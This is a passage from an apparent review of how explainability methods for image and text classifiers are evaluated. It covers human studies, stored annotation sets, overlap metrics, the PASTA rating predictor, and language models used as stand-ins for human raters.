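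The classifier's poor accuracy is a serious problem for that conclusion. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the classifier recognised 47% of the 45 angry faces and 67% of the 69 happy ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 59%, whereas always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A classifier that can barely do the task on whole images cannot show which pixels matter for it, so we should expect its rankings to be unstable.

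The human ranking isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Guided backpropagation, the method that helped people most, tends to redraw an image's edges, which are what a person needs to recognise a smile. It may have helped by showing people the face instead of what the model based its prediction on.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants and several image tasks. They found that the usefulness of a saliency method varied widely between tasks. Baer and colleagues, who review this study, report no clear link between the methods' correctness scores and people's ability to predict the model, and a negative link on some datasets. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden the effect of correctness.

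### An experiment with known answers

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems with their artificial task, in which each item was a curve of 200 points. A stretch of 30 points contained either a peak or a valley, which determined whether a simulated AI answered A or B. The rest of the curve contained random bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the right stretch. The researchers made the explanations less correct by shifting the highlighted area sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true stretch.

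Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Because the researchers defined correctness as overlap with a known region, we can calculate the score each explanation would get against a stored mask of that region. The scores in the table do not account for the noise and smoothing the researchers added to make the heatmaps look realistic.

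| Correctness | IoU | Score (1 − MAE) | Correct predictions by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 0.74 | 0.955 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.910 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 0.38 | 0.865 | 52.5% |

People who saw explanations that scored 0.91 did little better than guess, even though that score looks nearly perfect. A further drop to 0.865 made no meaningful difference to their performance. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true loss could be anything from about 15 points to none. Scores and people's performance moved in the same direction, but equal differences in score had very unequal effects. This was a favourable test, because the mask showed exactly what the AI used. A mask that shows only what annotators found relevant could do worse.

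The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

The task was simple and artificial, and every group received some explanation, so we cannot tell from the study whether the worst explanations were useless or misleading.

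### People and a model with the same image fragments

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* compared people and a model more directly. It used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and cut each down to its most important 5% in four ways. Two versions came from an earlier study in which people picked out the relevant areas, either by looking at them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or by drawing around them. The other two came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions, both applied to a ResNet-152 classifier (another design from 2015).

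In each of two experiments, 24 people saw a label, such as "windmill", and then a fragment, and decided whether the two matched. The second experiment was harder because the wrong labels were always similar to the right ones. Afterwards, 32 of these people rated all 240 fragments from 1 to 10. The researchers also gave the fragments to the classifier and counted how often the right class ranked among the classifier's top five out of 365 classes. The table gives the results for objects and indoor scenes, with error rates from the second experiment.

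| Source of the fragment | Objects: people's errors | Objects: rating | Objects: model correct | Indoor: people's errors | Indoor: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.7 | 80% | 9.0% | 6.8 |
| Gaze | 4.0% | 9.4 | 35% | 6.2% | 7.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 8.6 | 50% | 16.2% | 4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.7 | 30% | 6.0% | 7.2 |

People and the model both did better with XRAI's fragments than with Grad-CAM's for objects. For landscapes, both did better with Grad-CAM's, although the difference in people's errors was not significant. The researchers conclude that people and the model largely agree about explanation methods.

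The indoor scenes make this less convincing. The model recognised none of them from any of the 5% fragments, so its results could not be used to compare the methods at that size. When the researchers enlarged the fragments to at least a quarter of the image, XRAI became the best method for the model on indoor scenes. It had been the worst for people at 5%, but the researchers did not test people with the larger fragments.

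The result for drawings gives some support to using stored annotations, because the model recognised objects more often from the areas people had drawn than from those either explanation method had extracted from the model. For lighthouses and windmills, people's drawings were therefore a good guide to what the model could use. Gaze areas largely overlapped with the drawings and worked equally well for people, but they worked much worse for the model, possibly because they were scattered blobs with sharp edges. The recording method can therefore matter as much as the areas recorded.

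### Ratings and performance

The cat and dog ratings correlated at only 0.428 with the human-attention masks. This doesn't show that the ratings are the better measure, because both should be judged by whether they predict what people can do with an explanation.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried to show that nearly any explanation, however poor, increases satisfaction. People solved chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help and rated the assistant.

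The data do not support the claim about satisfaction that the abstract presents as a finding. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, either with the practice session (p = 0.504) or with the assistant (p = 0.851), so the study did not show that empty explanations were more satisfying than none. About 30 people in each group answered the survey, too few to rule out moderate differences.

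The group with useful explanations did perform better on the new puzzles than the group with empty ones. It averaged 0.129 on the researchers' measure, which rewards fast solutions with few moves, compared with 0.102 (p = 0.024). The group with no explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from the average for the group with useful ones. The researchers had discarded 163 of 371 attempts because people gave up, took too long or made too many mistakes, though they discarded a similar share from each group. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its abstract makes, namely that ratings failed to separate useful explanations from empty ones, although people learned more from the useful ones.

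Baer and colleagues found a similar gap. The share of participants who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59% with fully correct explanations and 37% with explanations that were 55% correct, even though the latter group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly close to zero when they were not. Participants could not tell from their own experience when worse explanations failed to help them, which is when developers most need the ratings to be informative.

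In the image-fragment study, by contrast, ratings closely followed people's errors. The difference may be due to the question raters were asked. Those raters answered "How well does the segment depict the category?", which is nearly the same as the task they had just done. The chess players and Baer's participants rated their satisfaction or their understanding, so they had to judge what they had learned. Ratings are more likely to predict performance when people rate something they can see in the explanation.

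Task performance can also mislead. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict rental prices and asked which model was more accurate. With SHAP, a popular method for scoring each input's importance, 61.6% of answers were correct. The figure was 54.8% with random numbers presented as an explanation, higher than with the true weights of one of the simple models (50.9%).

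The random numbers contained no information, so people must have based their answers on something else. The researchers suggest that people picked the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten examples in one version of the data and six of ten in the other, close to the 49.5% and 60.2% that people with random explanations scored. Without this control group, SHAP would seem nearly 12 points better than guessing, but its advantage over random explanations was about 7 points.

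### What each result can support

A match with stored annotations supports the claim that an explanation highlights what the annotators considered relevant. A researcher can conclude that the model relies on sensible evidence only if a separate test also shows that the explanation is faithful. They can conclude that the explanation method is faithful only if they already know that the model relies on the marked area. Using more annotators does not remove either requirement.

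A high rating is evidence that people like or accept an explanation. It may also indicate that they can use the explanation, if the rating question is close to the task and someone has checked the ratings against performance. It is weak evidence that people understand the model, even when they say they do.

If people do a task better with an explanation than with an empty or random one, this supports the claim that the explanation helps people like them with that task. Doing better than with no explanation is not enough. If the task is to predict the model's output, success is also evidence of understanding, but not proof. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 people predicted the AI's output well from fully correct explanations, but 11 of them could not say what that output depended on.

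## Which explanations can a stored annotation set not score?

Researchers cannot use stored annotations to score an explanation that differs from them in input, task or form. For example, they can use a mask for the label "cat" on one photograph to score any saliency map that explains "cat" on that photograph, including maps from methods invented later, but not a map for another photograph, a map that explains why a classifier answered "indoors", or a sentence about the cat.

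### Inputs and classes

The image set from Mohseni and colleagues covers common objects, with 50 PASCAL VOC photographs for each of 20 classes, such as trains, sofas and sheep, and five ImageNet photographs for each of another 20, some of which overlap with the first group. The newsgroup posts are all about medicine or electronics. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so most of the labels that an ImageNet classifier can give have no mask, and a team whose model reads X-rays cannot use the set.

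Zhang and colleagues built Saliency-Bench to cover more ground.

| Task | Images | Images with marks | Form of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 5,000 | 3,454 | Drawn areas |
| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | 3,052 | Drawn areas |
| Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | 2,625 | Outlines |
| Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | 281 | Outlines |
| Prohibited item in baggage or none | 17,654 | 8,827 | Boxes |
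| Pets (37 breeds) | 7,390 | 7,349 | Animal cut-outs |
| Actions (127 classes) | 11,511 | 11,511 | Cut-outs |
| Objects (20 classes) | 4,318 | 4,318 | Object cut-outs |

The newer set has about 56,000 images, compared with 1,100 in the older set, but only about 41,000 have marks. Most of the unmarked images show healthy scans or harmless bags. If a classifier clears a bag, a security inspector may well want to know why, but there is no stored mark to score the explanation against. It also isn't obvious what an annotator should circle to explain that a bag contains no knife.

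Annotations can be accurate for a photograph but unsuited to the task, as in the pet images. The mask outlines the whole animal whether the label is "dog" or "beagle", so a map that highlights only what distinguishes a beagle from other dogs would lose points.

Results on one kind of input may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues tested six saliency methods on the classifier ResNet-18. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the second-highest overlap with the marks for objects and the lowest for men and women. (These figures need some caution, because the paper's discussion praises Grad-CAM on the medical scans, where its own results give Grad-CAM the lowest overlap of the six.)

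### Neurons that respond to unlabelled concepts

Stored labels can also score feature descriptions. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five image collections in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, and added colour names automatically. The resulting dataset, Broden, has 1,197 concepts, most labelled pixel by pixel.

To describe a neuron in an image network, the program runs every Broden image through the network and keeps the 0.5% of locations where the neuron activates most strongly. It then computes the IoU between those locations and the pixels labelled with each concept, over the whole dataset. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the description if that IoU is above 0.04.

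Suppose the neuron's strongest locations cover 10,000 pixels, Broden has 20,000 pixels labelled "lamp", and 4,000 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 4,000/26,000, or 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.04, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. The threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when less than 8% of each overlaps. But a high threshold would rule out large concepts. If sky filled a tenth of all the images, a neuron that responded only to sky could score at most 0.05.

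Labelling neurons from Broden's stored annotations requires no new human judgement and works for any network of the same general type. However, the labels can only come from Broden's vocabulary, and Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. For example, people described one neuron as a detector of windows, while the program labelled it "chequered".

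Labels fitted neurons better in the last layer than in the first. Bau and colleagues showed raters image patches that strongly activated neurons in a network trained to recognise places, and asked whether a description fitted most of the patches. In the last layer, raters accepted 71% of the program's descriptions and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of those neurons well.

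The later layers of networks trained on ImageNet are also a problem for stored annotation sets. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept, as estimated by another model. In a late layer of ResNet-50, Network Dissection averaged 0.124, and INVERT, which chooses from ImageNet's own class labels, averaged 0.187.

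Oikarinen and colleagues think Broden did poorly because it lacks concepts such as animal species, which ImageNet classifiers have to tell apart. The best label for a neuron that responds to one breed of dog is then "dog". Combining Broden labels into descriptions like "dog OR cat" raised the average only to 0.140, which makes sense if the right word is missing. Since INVERT also reuses stored labels, the problem seems to be which labels Broden contains. But the two methods also choose labels by different rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary.

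### One reference text and many good explanations

For written explanations, the stored annotation is usually a reference text that a person wrote for each item. A program then measures how similar the new explanation is to that text. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE mainly count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. This practice continues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which uses similarity to human explanations as evidence of plausibility.

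In one item from *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for written explanations about images, a model had to explain why a photograph does not show people flying kites at the beach. The reference text is "construction site is different from the beach". One model wrote "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street", which the researchers considered to describe the image accurately and justify the answer. The two sentences share no words, so any measure that counts exact word matches gives the model zero.

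The *e-ViL* researchers collected human scores for 3,566 explanations from four models and correlated them with the similarity scores.

| Measure | Questions about photographs | Whether a sentence fits a photograph | Questions about film scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

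For film scenes, the BLEU and ROUGE correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that explanations of these scenes are more speculative, so a wider range of them can be good. If so, reference texts are least suitable for scoring the explanations that most need human judgement.

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, found similar results with explanations that people had written for three diagrams of causes and effects. Word-overlap measures correlated with ratings of informativeness at 0.09 to 0.33, and BLEURT, a measure trained to judge text, at 0.39. Raters gave "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" 7 out of 7, but it scored only 0.19 on the simplest version of BLEU. Another diagram's explanation, which ended "cost then buys??", scored 0.28, although raters gave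 it 2. The researchers had removed explanations on which raters disagreed, so the correlations for ordinary explanations may be lower.

Overlap scores may also measure the wrong quality. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with people's judgements of grammar but not with their judgements of whether an explanation was sufficient or concise.

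Overlap metrics work better when there is an agreed model answer. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers answers to German legal problems, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR correlated with human grades at about 0.7 on 45 solutions. But the graders marked the answers against the same reference solution that the metrics used, so some agreement was inevitable. This suggests that a reference text is better suited to scoring explanations that must contain a fixed list of points than to scoring explanations in general.

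The reference text may be poor. According to *WT5?!* (2020), many of the explanations in CoS-E, a set for commonsense questions, are low in quality or nonsensical. One explanation of why applying for a job leads to being employed reads "being employed applying for job". In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to choose between CoS-E's explanations and ones by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's in 78.9% of cases and CoS-E's in 7.2%, and the rest were ties.

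If a model writes better explanations than the reference texts, the improvement can only lower its similarity score. This already happened with GPT-3 on one dataset, and current models write far better.

### Annotators who differ from the users

Crowdworkers could do this part of Mohseni and colleagues' annotation because it is easy to see that "doctor" and "prescription" make a newsgroup post medical. But suppose a hospital wants to sort patients' messages by urgency. A doctor checking the classifier needs to know whether it detected a dangerous combination of drugs, and most crowdworkers would not know which two drug names to mark.

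Oikarinen and colleagues raise the same concern about live ratings. Their crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Adding raters can reduce such errors but cannot supply expertise, so the researchers warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over those that need specialist knowledge. Stored labels from the same kind of worker probably have the same bias.

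Clinciu and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred short, simple explanations, but expert users wanted every possible reason, stated briefly. If an engineer's explanation lists four causes and the reference text gives only one, BLEU will penalize the other three because their words don't appear in the reference text.

Even expert annotations can only test an explanation against what the experts set out to mark. Zhang and colleagues describe their lung dataset as "disease risk estimation", but the radiologists marked where nodules were. Their outlines can show whether a map highlights the nodule, but not whether it highlights the features, such as an irregular edge, that would make a radiologist suspect cancer.

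### How a set ages

A public set becomes less informative as researchers use it to choose between versions of their methods. Suppose a team tries 30 equally good settings whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 30 will typically score about two points above the average, and a paper that reports only this score will seem to show progress.

The closest real case comes from Choe and colleagues, who found no progress among programs that locate objects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists averages after equal tuning of 61.2 for CAM, the 2016 method, and 59.2 to 60.9 for its five successors. Teams had used fully annotated images to choose their settings. Many later methods had added settings that hide parts of the image during training, and these only made the results worse.

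The choice of settings had large effects, although uneven cut-offs also contributed. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), the first version of the study, found that randomly chosen settings would probably do worse on a set of bird photographs than a blob in the centre of the image.

Developers can also train directly on the marks. The software for Saliency-Bench supplies human marks with the training images. Models trained to match masks can agree with them more closely while still relying on shortcuts almost as much. The software keeps a separate test portion, but that is also public.

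Another risk is that a language model's training data may include the reference texts, in which case the model could score well by repeating them from memory. This is an inference from benchmarks in general, since the studies here did not measure it for explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues did observe a milder form of copying when they put CoS-E explanations in GPT-3's prompt. The model reproduced one of the set's recurring phrases, including the misspelling "trough" for "through". Such copying raises the overlap score without improving the explanation.

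An annotation set also becomes less useful when researchers move on to other kinds of explanation. Masks cannot score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and even Broden can score only descriptions of the inputs that activate a neuron. Some recent descriptions instead cover how a neuron affects the model's output, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that these will need a different evaluation method.

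### Bigger sets, hidden marks and new annotations

One possible remedy is to build larger and more varied sets, but this is expensive. At the rates that Mohseni and colleagues paid, ten drawings for every image in Saliency-Bench would cost about $22,600 in wages, and more for the scans, which need experts. The same money could instead pay for more annotators per image. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check 50,000 images for one neuron concept costs about $600, so adding 100 concepts would cost about $60,000.

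Merging existing labels is much cheaper but carries over their gaps. To combine its sources, Broden drops distinctions such as "left" and "top", so evaluators cannot use it to confirm that a neuron responds only to left legs. Automation can also let in bad annotations. *e-ViL* used automatic filters to build its largest dataset, and human judges found that 17% of that dataset's reference explanations justified the answer weakly or not at all.

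For written explanations, a set could store several reference texts per item, which multiplies the writing cost. Evidence from another task suggests that several references may not be enough. *RECOM* (2026) compared answers to Reddit questions with several human replies to each question. The answers scored 85.3% to 86.6% on BERTScore, but answers paired with replies to the wrong question still scored 84.2%.

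Holding back part of an annotation set is a cheap way to guard against tuning. For saliency maps, only the marks need to be secret, so the photographs can stay public. Hiding the marks for 300 of Mohseni and colleagues' 1,500 items would withhold annotations that cost $120 in wages. But someone would have to run a scoring service for as long as people used the set, and outsiders could no longer recompute those scores. Hidden items can also make a set harder to reuse. The test set of the film-scene dataset in *e-ViL* had not been released, so *e-ViL* had to use the validation set for testing and take a new validation set from the training data.

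Periodic re-annotation addresses more of the problems, because a team can change the annotators, the instructions and the form of the marks. If the team replaces a set that costs F after every k rounds, each round costs F/k. Replacing the $40 set of cat and dog marks after every five rounds would cost $8 a round, a fifth of the price of live ratings.

However, scores based on new annotations can't be compared directly with scores based on old ones. Researchers released ECQA to fix the quality problems in CoS-E, and its annotators also had to explain why the other answers were wrong. When Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with ECQA's instead of CoS-E's, GPT-3's large lead became a near tie, 45.7% to 44.5%, although the questions came from the same collection and the model had not changed. A team therefore has to score older methods again after each re-annotation, which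 takes little work if their code still runs.

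## Can a model stand in for the human raters?

A team that finds stored marks too limited can instead store people's ratings of explanations and train a model to predict them. The model can then rate new explanations. Unlike a mask, it can score an explanation for a photograph that nobody has annotated, and it isn't restricted to heatmaps.

The team already has human ratings for the old methods and wants to know whether a new one is better. A model is therefore a useful stand-in for the raters only if it ranks kinds of explanation it has never seen in the same order as people would.

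### How PASTA works

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings to build PASTA, a stand-in for people who rate explanations of image classifiers. The final version appeared in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

They took 1,000 photographs from four collections of everyday objects, pets and cars, indoor scenes, and monuments. They explained the outputs of seven classifiers with 20 methods. Fourteen of the methods produce saliency maps. The other six are concept-based, meaning they explain a label with a weighted list of concepts, such as "wheel" and "headlight" for a car. Many methods work with several classifiers, so there were 46 pairs of method and classifier. People rated about 21 explanations for each photograph.

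The raters were 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37. Five of them judged each explanation, answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The first question asked whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves. The others covered trust, ease of understanding, whether people of any background could understand the explanation, and how much it changed when the researchers altered the photograph slightly or strongly.

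The researchers taught the raters about deep learning and explanation methods, and met them weekly to clear up confusion. This probably made the ratings more consistent but less typical of a new user's. By the paper's totals, each person rated about 4,400 explanations, so its figure of 147 cannot be right. It is also hard for 24 people from one country to judge whether an explanation would make sense in every culture.

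To compute its score, PASTA first uses a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text together, to convert the explanation into a list of numbers. For a saliency map, the model's input is the photograph with the heatmap on top, much as the raters saw it. For a concept-based explanation, its input is a text listing the 15 most important concepts. A small neural network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the classifier's label. The researchers trained only this small network, using the most common of the five ratings as its target.

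At the rate paid in the cat and dog study, the 105,500 answers to the first question alone would cost $2,110, as much as 53 of that study's rounds of live ratings. Few teams would run that many rounds, so a stand-in like PASTA saves money mainly when many teams share it.

### How well PASTA predicts ratings

The table shows the Spearman correlation between PASTA's predictions and people's ratings, which measures how closely the predictions follow the order of the ratings. The predictions come from the version of PASTA built on SigLIP, one of four vision-language models the researchers tried. The last column compares one randomly chosen rater with the most common rating.

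| Question | PASTA | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to most people | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Change after a slight alteration | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Change after a strong alteration | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The comparison somewhat favours the raters over PASTA, because each rater's own vote helps decide which rating is most common. Comparing each rater with the other four would lower the raters' figures. Even so, PASTA is of little use for the last four questions. For the last two, this may be because the network never receives the altered photograph. The paper mentions only one image and its explanation as input.

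PASTA's typical error was about one point on the five-point scale. That is too large for judging a single heatmap, but a team usually compares averages. If the errors are random, averaging over 100 photographs reduces the error to about 0.1 points. The 46 pairs had average ratings from 2.00 to 3.50, so an error of 0.1 would be small enough to tell many of them apart.

Averaging does not help if the errors all go in the same direction, which is likely when a new method produces heatmaps unlike any in the training data. The researchers tried to guard against this by testing PASTA only on photographs and method-classifier pairs that were absent from training. But because they split the data by the 46 pairs and not by the 20 methods, Grad-CAM on one classifier could be in the training data while Grad-CAM on another was in the test data.

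That is still a meaningful test, because the same method can get very different ratings on another classifier. FullGrad, for example, got the highest average rating of all on ResNet-50 (3.50) but only 2.28 on a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier. But we can't infer from a correlation of 0.50 on new pairs how PASTA would do on a new method.

### Methods that PASTA has not seen

In a small test in the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers applied PASTA to RISE and guided backpropagation, two saliency methods that were not in the training data, and to Grad-CAM, which was. They compared the scores with published results from the Human Saliency Imitator, a program that predicts which parts of an image people would highlight.

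| Method | Difference from imitated human maps (lower is better) | PASTA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The paper calls the rankings consistent, but RISE and Grad-CAM swap places. Their PASTA scores are close enough to call a tie, but the two methods are far apart on the other measure. PASTA did rank guided backpropagation clearly last. However, the test compares PASTA with another model's output, and no people rated the three methods for it. The conference paper by Kazmierczak and colleagues omits this test.

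The existing ratings would allow a much better test. Researchers could train PASTA on 19 of the 20 methods, predict the average rating of the excluded method on every classifier, and check whether the predictions rank it correctly against the others. They could repeat this for each method without recruiting anyone. A harder test would be to train PASTA only on saliency maps and test it on concept-based explanations.

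PASTA seems to have learned some shortcuts. RISE normally hides random parts of an image and keeps the masks that preserve the classifier's confidence in the label. The researchers modified it to also optimize for a high PASTA score, and large heatmaps tended to score well. When they ignored the classifier's confidence entirely, the heatmaps began to highlight irrelevant areas and miss relevant ones. In one example, the PASTA score rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while an automated faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033.

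Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimizing only for PASTA would neglect how the model behaves, and they suggest using it alongside a measure of faithfulness. This is sensible because the human ratings had almost no correlation with faithfulness (at most about 0.11 across four automated tests), so even a perfect version of PASTA would measure only plausibility.

They also used PASTA to study larger classifiers and found that, for methods like Grad-CAM, predicted ratings fell as the classifier grew. The result is believable because some of the heatmaps they inspected had distracting marks in the background. But they did not ask people to rate these heatmaps, so it remains a prediction about human opinion.

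### Predicting whether people understand a neuron

Another dataset records people's performance on a task rather than their opinions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could understand single units (roughly, neurons) in nine image models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

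The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. They estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, one of the smaller models, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They therefore released the data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* so that others could develop automated measures to replace such experiments.

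They tried two predictors of their own, expecting people to understand a unit better if it responded to one small area of an image or to few images. Neither property reliably predicted the scores.

The dataset has no fixed test split, because the right choice depends on the purpose. A measure meant for new models should be tested on a model that was absent from training. The type of explanation matters too. The dataset includes both real images and synthetic ones generated to activate the unit, and in a few models the scores for the two types were only moderately correlated. A stand-in trained on real images may therefore fail on synthetic ones.

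Task difficulty is another limit. With real images, people were right about 80% of the time when the two new images were the most extreme examples. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme ones, and the units that had been easiest to understand did not necessarily stay easy. Even if a model perfectly predicted scores on the easy version of the task, its predictions could be of little use for judging how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

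Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used the dataset to test a simple stand-in. They put the human experiments' cost at $12,000. Their program does the participants' task with LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. It compares each new image x with the nine strongly activating images x₁ to x₉ and keeps the best match:

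similarity(x) = max over k of LPIPS similarity(x, xₖ)

The program then picks the new image with the higher value. Its choices matched people's reasonably well in the early layers of a ResNet-50 classifier, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not in the later layers. A likely reason is that early layers respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS can compare, while later layers respond to kinds of object. A person can see what two photographs of dogs have in common even when the photographs look very different.

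Klindt and colleagues reasonably responded by limiting the rest of their analysis to an early layer. But they then switched to a ResNet-50 trained on other images, and to a related measure, the average similarity among a unit's five most activating images. Using this measure, they found that certain combinations of neurons were easier to interpret than single neurons. The human data covered neither that network nor any combinations of neurons, so this conclusion assumes that the measure works in cases where nobody had checked it against human judgements.

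*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces computed measures of how clear a neuron's concept is, how similar two concepts are, and whether a neuron mixes several, and checks them against its own user studies. It reports that the measures often did better than the participants, and suggests that they can be more reliable than people. That may help someone who wants to know what a neuron does, but it is a drawback when predicting what people will understand, because a program that finds patterns people miss will overestimate how clear the neuron is to them.

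### Language models as participants

A researcher can give a general-purpose language model the same instructions and questions that people would get, without first training it on stored ratings. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral.

They repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne, who had compared two kinds of explanation for an app's decisions. A causal explanation gives the reason for a decision, for example that a driver is over the alcohol limit because they drank five units. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, for example that the driver would have been under the limit after two units. Some participants saw decisions about this familiar topic, and others saw decisions about whether an unknown chemical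 was safe.

Participants first rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases, without explanations, and said how confident they were. For each of these three tasks, the original study tested for an effect of topic, an effect of explanation type, and an interaction between the two, giving nine outcomes.

The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the nine human results. Qwen 2 matched all the human results on the prediction task, so its three failures concerned helpfulness or confidence. Confidence was the hardest to match for every model. The researchers suggest that a model's answer reflects what is most probable, not how certain the model is.

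The set-up also affected the results. Models that could see their earlier answers tended to match people better, though less consistently. Averaging several runs, rather than treating each run as a separate participant, improved the match in 11 of 14 cases and left it unchanged in the other three. A researcher who doesn't already know the human result can't check which set-up is right, and could choose the one that gives the answer they prefer.

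Six matches out of nine is hard to interpret, because some could be luck and nobody knows how many of the nine outcomes a second group of people would reproduce. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using language models for early checks before a study with people, but do not expect the models to replace interviews or measure whether doctors really trust a system.

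Today's language models are far more capable, but not necessarily better participants. The prediction task is meant to show how much people learn from an explanation. A model that can already work out from a driver's weight and drinks whether the driver is over the limit will do well whatever explanation it is given, so its results will not show which kind of explanation helps people more.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a newer test, in which language models rated images instead of written explanations. Four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated images that three methods had generated to show what 100 features respond to. The raters were not told which method had made which images. People and both models gave the highest scores to the same method, EnergyDPS. This test is closer to what a stand-in has to do, because nobody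 had trained the models on ratings of these methods. But with only three methods, a model choosing at random would pick the same winner a third of the time.

Agreement on individual items can be much lower. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied tasks other than explanation, such as simplifying sentences and planning travel. They combined language-model ratings with existing metrics, and used fewer than 100 human ratings to set the weight of each. With the model Qwen3-32B, this improved on a plain language-model judge in all five tasks. However, the correlation with human judgements was still only 0.15 to 0.38, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

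They also describe two checks that would suit a model standing in for human raters of explanations. One measures how often the score falls when someone deliberately makes an output worse, and the other how stable the score is when someone changes only the wording. Neither check needs new human ratings, so a team could run both on a new kind of explanation before trusting the scores.

### Language models as arbiters

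In the 2025 ReproNLP report, Belz and colleagues began using language models to decide which result is more typical when two laboratories repeat the same human evaluation and get conflicting results. For each disputed experiment, they chose as many different models as there had been human raters per item, gave the models nearly the same instructions as the raters, and combined their answers in the same way.

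They did this for three experiments, none of which concerned explanations. The clearest result was for factual errors in scientific definitions. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' definitions. The original raters had put the systems in the same order, also with wide gaps. The repeat study had found hardly any difference between them. The models' results therefore supported the original study.

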